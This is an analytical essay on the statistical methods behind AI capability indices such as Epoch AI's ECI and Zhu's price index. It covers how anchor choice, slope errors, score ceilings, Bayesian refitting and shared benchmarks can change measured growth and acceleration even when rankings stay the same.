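A stitched index links each new test to the old ones, and its builder must decide what to hold fixed. ECI re-estimates everything together, while the unofficial index holds published scores fixed. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a capability scale from 64 benchmarks to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. Zhu first estimates the difficulty and slope of ten benchmarks, called anchors, then holds those values fixed while estimating everything else.

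This choice can change the trend. Suppose three models come out a year apart and score as follows on two tests, each with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | not taken | 46% |

The easy test puts B 1.35 log-odds units above A, while the hard test puts it only 0.81 above. An index that fits all the scores together by least squares averages these gaps to 1.08 and puts C another 1.09 above B, so growth appears steady. If the index instead fixes its estimates for A and B after the easy test, their gap stays at 1.35, C is only 0.96 above B, and growth appears to slow by 29%. Both methods use the same five scores and rank the models identically.

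Freezing scores helps readers because a published score never changes, but it also preserves early mistakes. It is probably not the main reason for the slowdown here, because when the unofficial index's author tested old models on newer tests, their scores stayed within 1%. For GPT-5, that is about 16 points, too little to remove most of the slowdown.

Few tests connect the models from before and after the 2024 acceleration. Zhu accepted a benchmark as an anchor only if it had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separated recent models. Only ten of the 64 benchmarks qualified, and all ten are among the 59 tests that Epoch AI uses in ECI. ECI also has other links, because Epoch AI compares the difficulty of tests wherever models have scores on several of them, but these ten are the ones with plenty of results from both periods. Model developers reported 40% of the scores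 on these ten tests, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks in Zhu's data.

Scores for older models are also less precise. On Zhu's scale, the median standard error is about twice as large for models released in 2024 as for those released in 2026, mostly because the older models have fewer results. The earlier pace of growth, which is the denominator of the acceleration ratio, is therefore less certain than the later one.

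The slope that an index assigns to each test also affects its estimate of growth. The distance between two models on a test is the difference in their log-odds divided by the slope, so an index that underestimates the slope by a sixth overestimates the distance by a fifth. Such errors can average out over many tests, but they affect the trend if the newest tests are all steeper than the index assumes.

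Corrections for faulty questions can change distances even more. In ECI, as in its WeirdML series, Epoch AI rescales scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers, which implies a ceiling of 57%. Raw scores of 25% and 50% would be corrected to 44% and 88%. This doubles the distance between the two models, from 1.1 to 2.2 log-odds units, without changing their order. The fit would offset some of this increase by giving the test a steeper slope.

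Even the way a builder counts tests affects an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight without adding any information. The paper also refitted its index 100 times with random benchmarks removed. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of tests alone could therefore change the pace by about a fifth in either direction.

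### Three estimates of the same models

ECI's history shows how much re-estimation can change the distances between models' scores. The first column of the table uses scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, converted to today's scale. The pace is in points per year.

| | November 2025 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.0 | 126.2 | 122 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | 135 |
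| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | 141 |
| Pace, GPT-4 to o1-mini | 8.9 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Pace, o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The order of the models never changes, but the acceleration ranges from 1.5 to 2.1. Measuring growth between these releases in November 2025 would have shown that the growth rate rose by about 50%. Ten months later, the same calculation for the same models showed that it more than doubled. The paper's own ratio of 1.95 is higher than 1.5 because it comes from a fitted line that bends in April 2024, not from three individual models.

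The distance from o1 to GPT-5 shrank from 8.8 points to 7.3 and then grew to 9, which affects the comparison with the unofficial index. With o1 at 141, the two indices would agree if Sol were at about 158 on the December values. Sol's September score of 161.1 can't be used to check this, because it comes from a different fit.

Smaller models' scores have also changed. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 nano at 138.8 in an earlier fit and 141.1 in the September fit. That increase equals about two months of growth at the frontier, but it did not affect the record because GPT-5 nano was never a frontier model.

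### The change to a Bayesian fit

Epoch AI changed its statistical method in late 2026. The original method fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a penalty on extreme values. For the September trend, Epoch AI measured uncertainty by refitting to 500 resampled versions of the data. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

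A Bayesian fit helps with measuring growth because it produces thousands of plausible versions of the whole index, each with a score for every model. Readers with those versions could calculate the acceleration in each one and see how much it varies. Separate intervals for o1 and Sol don't allow this, because they don't show whether the errors in the two scores are correlated.

According to Epoch AI, the new method treats a model's score on a test as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The average of the distribution is the expected score μ from the ECI equation, and its standard deviation is

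2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the noise on test b when the expected score is 50%. The noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, for example, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each test has its own σ_b, so noisier tests count for less.

The new fit also estimates from the data how much slopes vary between tests. It starts with a typical slope within a factor of about 1.6 of the middle one, and the scores can widen or narrow that range. This may help address the suspicion that steeper new tests caused part of the 2024 acceleration, because the fit sets no fixed limit on how much steeper they can be.

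A beta distribution cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The resulting index depends on this cutoff (Tim H, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, November 2026).

The cutoff matters because the fit depends on the log-odds of a score, which grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. Suppose a perfect score on one test were the only evidence about a model, and σ_b were 10 points. Raising the cutoff from 99.9% to 99.99% would then raise the best-fitting expected score from 98.8% to 99.3%. That would add 2.3 ECI points on a test as steep as ARC-AGI and 6 points on one as shallow as WeirdML. A model's other scores would reduce the effect. Perfect scores are most likely when new models take old tests, so the cutoff could change the distance between generations.

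Other methods can be less sensitive to the cutoff. Zhu first tried a beta distribution without Epoch AI's prior assumptions, but the calculation had no best answer because it could fit some tests with few scores almost exactly and treat them as nearly free of noise. Zhu then used a normal distribution on the log-odds, with the same noise level for every test. With this method, halving the distance between the cutoff and 100% changed the final price trend by only 0.01 a year.

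It is unclear whether the Bayesian method changed ECI's trend, because Epoch AI's data changed over the same months. To separate the two effects, Epoch AI would have to run both methods on the same scores. The doubling still appeared after both changes, so it does not depend on the old method alone.

### Nearly the same ranking, a different price trend

The best demonstration that rankings leave distances open comes from Zhu's price index. AI companies often sell a new model at about the price of the weaker one it replaces. Posted prices then barely move, although customers get more for their money. Zhu measures the price of a fixed level of capability with this equation:

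log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

β (beta) is the increase in log price for each additional unit of capability. The month effects trace the price of constant quality. From one month to the next, the index changes by the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability.

Zhu also checked whether models from different years did as well on the ten anchor tests as their overall capability predicted. On six of the nine tests with enough data, models from some years did better or worse than predicted. This could mean that newer models had seen the questions in training, although models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six tests, the new ranking of 496 models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the price index fell much more slowly.

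| How the index treats errors in capability | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Pulls uncertain scores toward a typical value | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Draws 20 plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The figures are in natural logarithms. In the first row, the price of a given capability falls by 59% a year with all the anchors and by 32% without the six. Zhu chose the third method before seeing the results. It gives a difference of 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so the difference could be zero. Zhu does not know which method is right, but expects the third to understate β because it draws the plausible values without using price information.

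Almost all of the change comes from β. In the first row, β fell from 1.00 to 0.48, while the gain in average capability over 18 months rose from 1.48 standard deviations to 1.55. β can halve without any change in the ranking. Suppose two models have log prices that differ by 1. If they are one unit of capability apart, each unit adds 1 to the log price. If a new fit puts them two units apart, each unit adds 0.5, and their order stays the same. A correlation of 0.998 also allows some changes in rank, with a typical shift of about nine places among 496 models.

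This result is a reason for caution about the distances between scores, but it isn't evidence that capability grew much more slowly than it seemed. Measured growth in average capability was about 5% larger without the six tests. Zhu's figures also describe the average model on sale, not the frontier, and because they are in standard deviations, they would not reveal a uniform stretching of the scale. They also don't show whether the ratio between earlier and later growth rates changed.

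Contamination is not the only possible cause. The six excluded tests are MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and the AI2 science questions, which mostly cover knowledge, science and everyday reasoning. The four remaining anchors are two mathematics tests, WeirdML and METR's time horizons. Removing the six makes the links depend more on mathematics and programming, which could change the distances even if no model had seen any of the questions before.

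*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for benchmark gaming in a different way, by comparing models' scores on tests whose results AI companies had publicised with their scores on other tests. Capability measured on the publicised tests was only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to less than three months of growth, and random splits of the tests often produced gaps about as large. But a constant bonus from gaming would not change the measured pace of growth. Gaming would inflate that pace if it increased over time, and the paper's comparison did not test for this.

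### What agreement between indices proves

High correlations between rankings are easy to get when the models range from small early ones to the latest leading ones. Zhu's capability scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with ECI across 504 models and 0.88 with release date across 757. Zhu calls these correlations the least informative part of the audit, because almost any competent measure would pass this check.

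Narrower comparisons show less agreement. Zhu fitted five benchmarks separately, using answers to individual questions, and compared each ranking with the overall scale. The median correlation was 0.73, and the correlation for chess puzzles was 0.10. The overall scale's correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.70 across 69 models. Arena covers fewer models, which can lower the correlation, but it is the only one of these outside rankings that does not use benchmark scores or release dates.

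Agreement among indices about acceleration is more informative than agreement about rank, but only if the indices could have made different mistakes. Many of them use the same tests, so they may share the same errors.

| Series | What it shares with ECI |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | is itself one of ECI's 59 tests |
| Epoch AI's mathematics index | FrontierMath and competition problems |
| WeirdML V2 | is itself one of ECI's 59 tests |
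| Intelligence Index | editions of FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and GPQA Diamond until September 2026 |
| Unofficial stitched index | GPQA Diamond and an edition of Terminal-Bench |
| Anthropic's version of ECI | the statistical approach and much of the public data |
| Zhu's capability scale | Epoch AI's benchmark database, including all ten anchors |
| Arena text ratings | no tests |

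ECI now includes METR's time horizon, but it did not at launch. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the near-doubling of ECI's pace in 2024 with METR's finding that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speedup. That agreement was better evidence of acceleration than the same agreement would be today, because the two series did not yet share an input.

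Including the time horizon probably has little direct effect. If a model has 20 equally informative scores and its time horizon alone would put it 10 points higher than the others do, its ECI would rise by about half a point. A single input like this could not have doubled the pace of growth.

Similar content is a bigger concern than shared questions. Newer, harder tests may have exaggerated the 2024 acceleration in both METR's results and ECI's, so the two could share this error even if they have no questions in common.

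The error rate of the detection method shows how much this matters. In the paper's simulations, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. If two indices had that error rate and made their mistakes independently, both would raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, it would be 38%, and the second index would add nothing. ECI and METR are somewhere between these extremes. (The real change in 2024 fell just short of the doubling that the paper required for a detection.)

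The indices also depend on the same few models. Of the six reasoning models that set ECI records from September 2024 to August 2025, five came from OpenAI and one from Google. If the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, as nostalgebraist argues, a second index confirms faster improvement on this kind of test only for OpenAI's models.

Indices can disagree even when they share tests and models. ECI and the unofficial index both use GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, and both score all of the leading OpenAI models, yet they disagree about growth since GPT-5. Their common inputs should have pushed them toward the same answer, so this disagreement is harder to explain away than their agreement about 2024.
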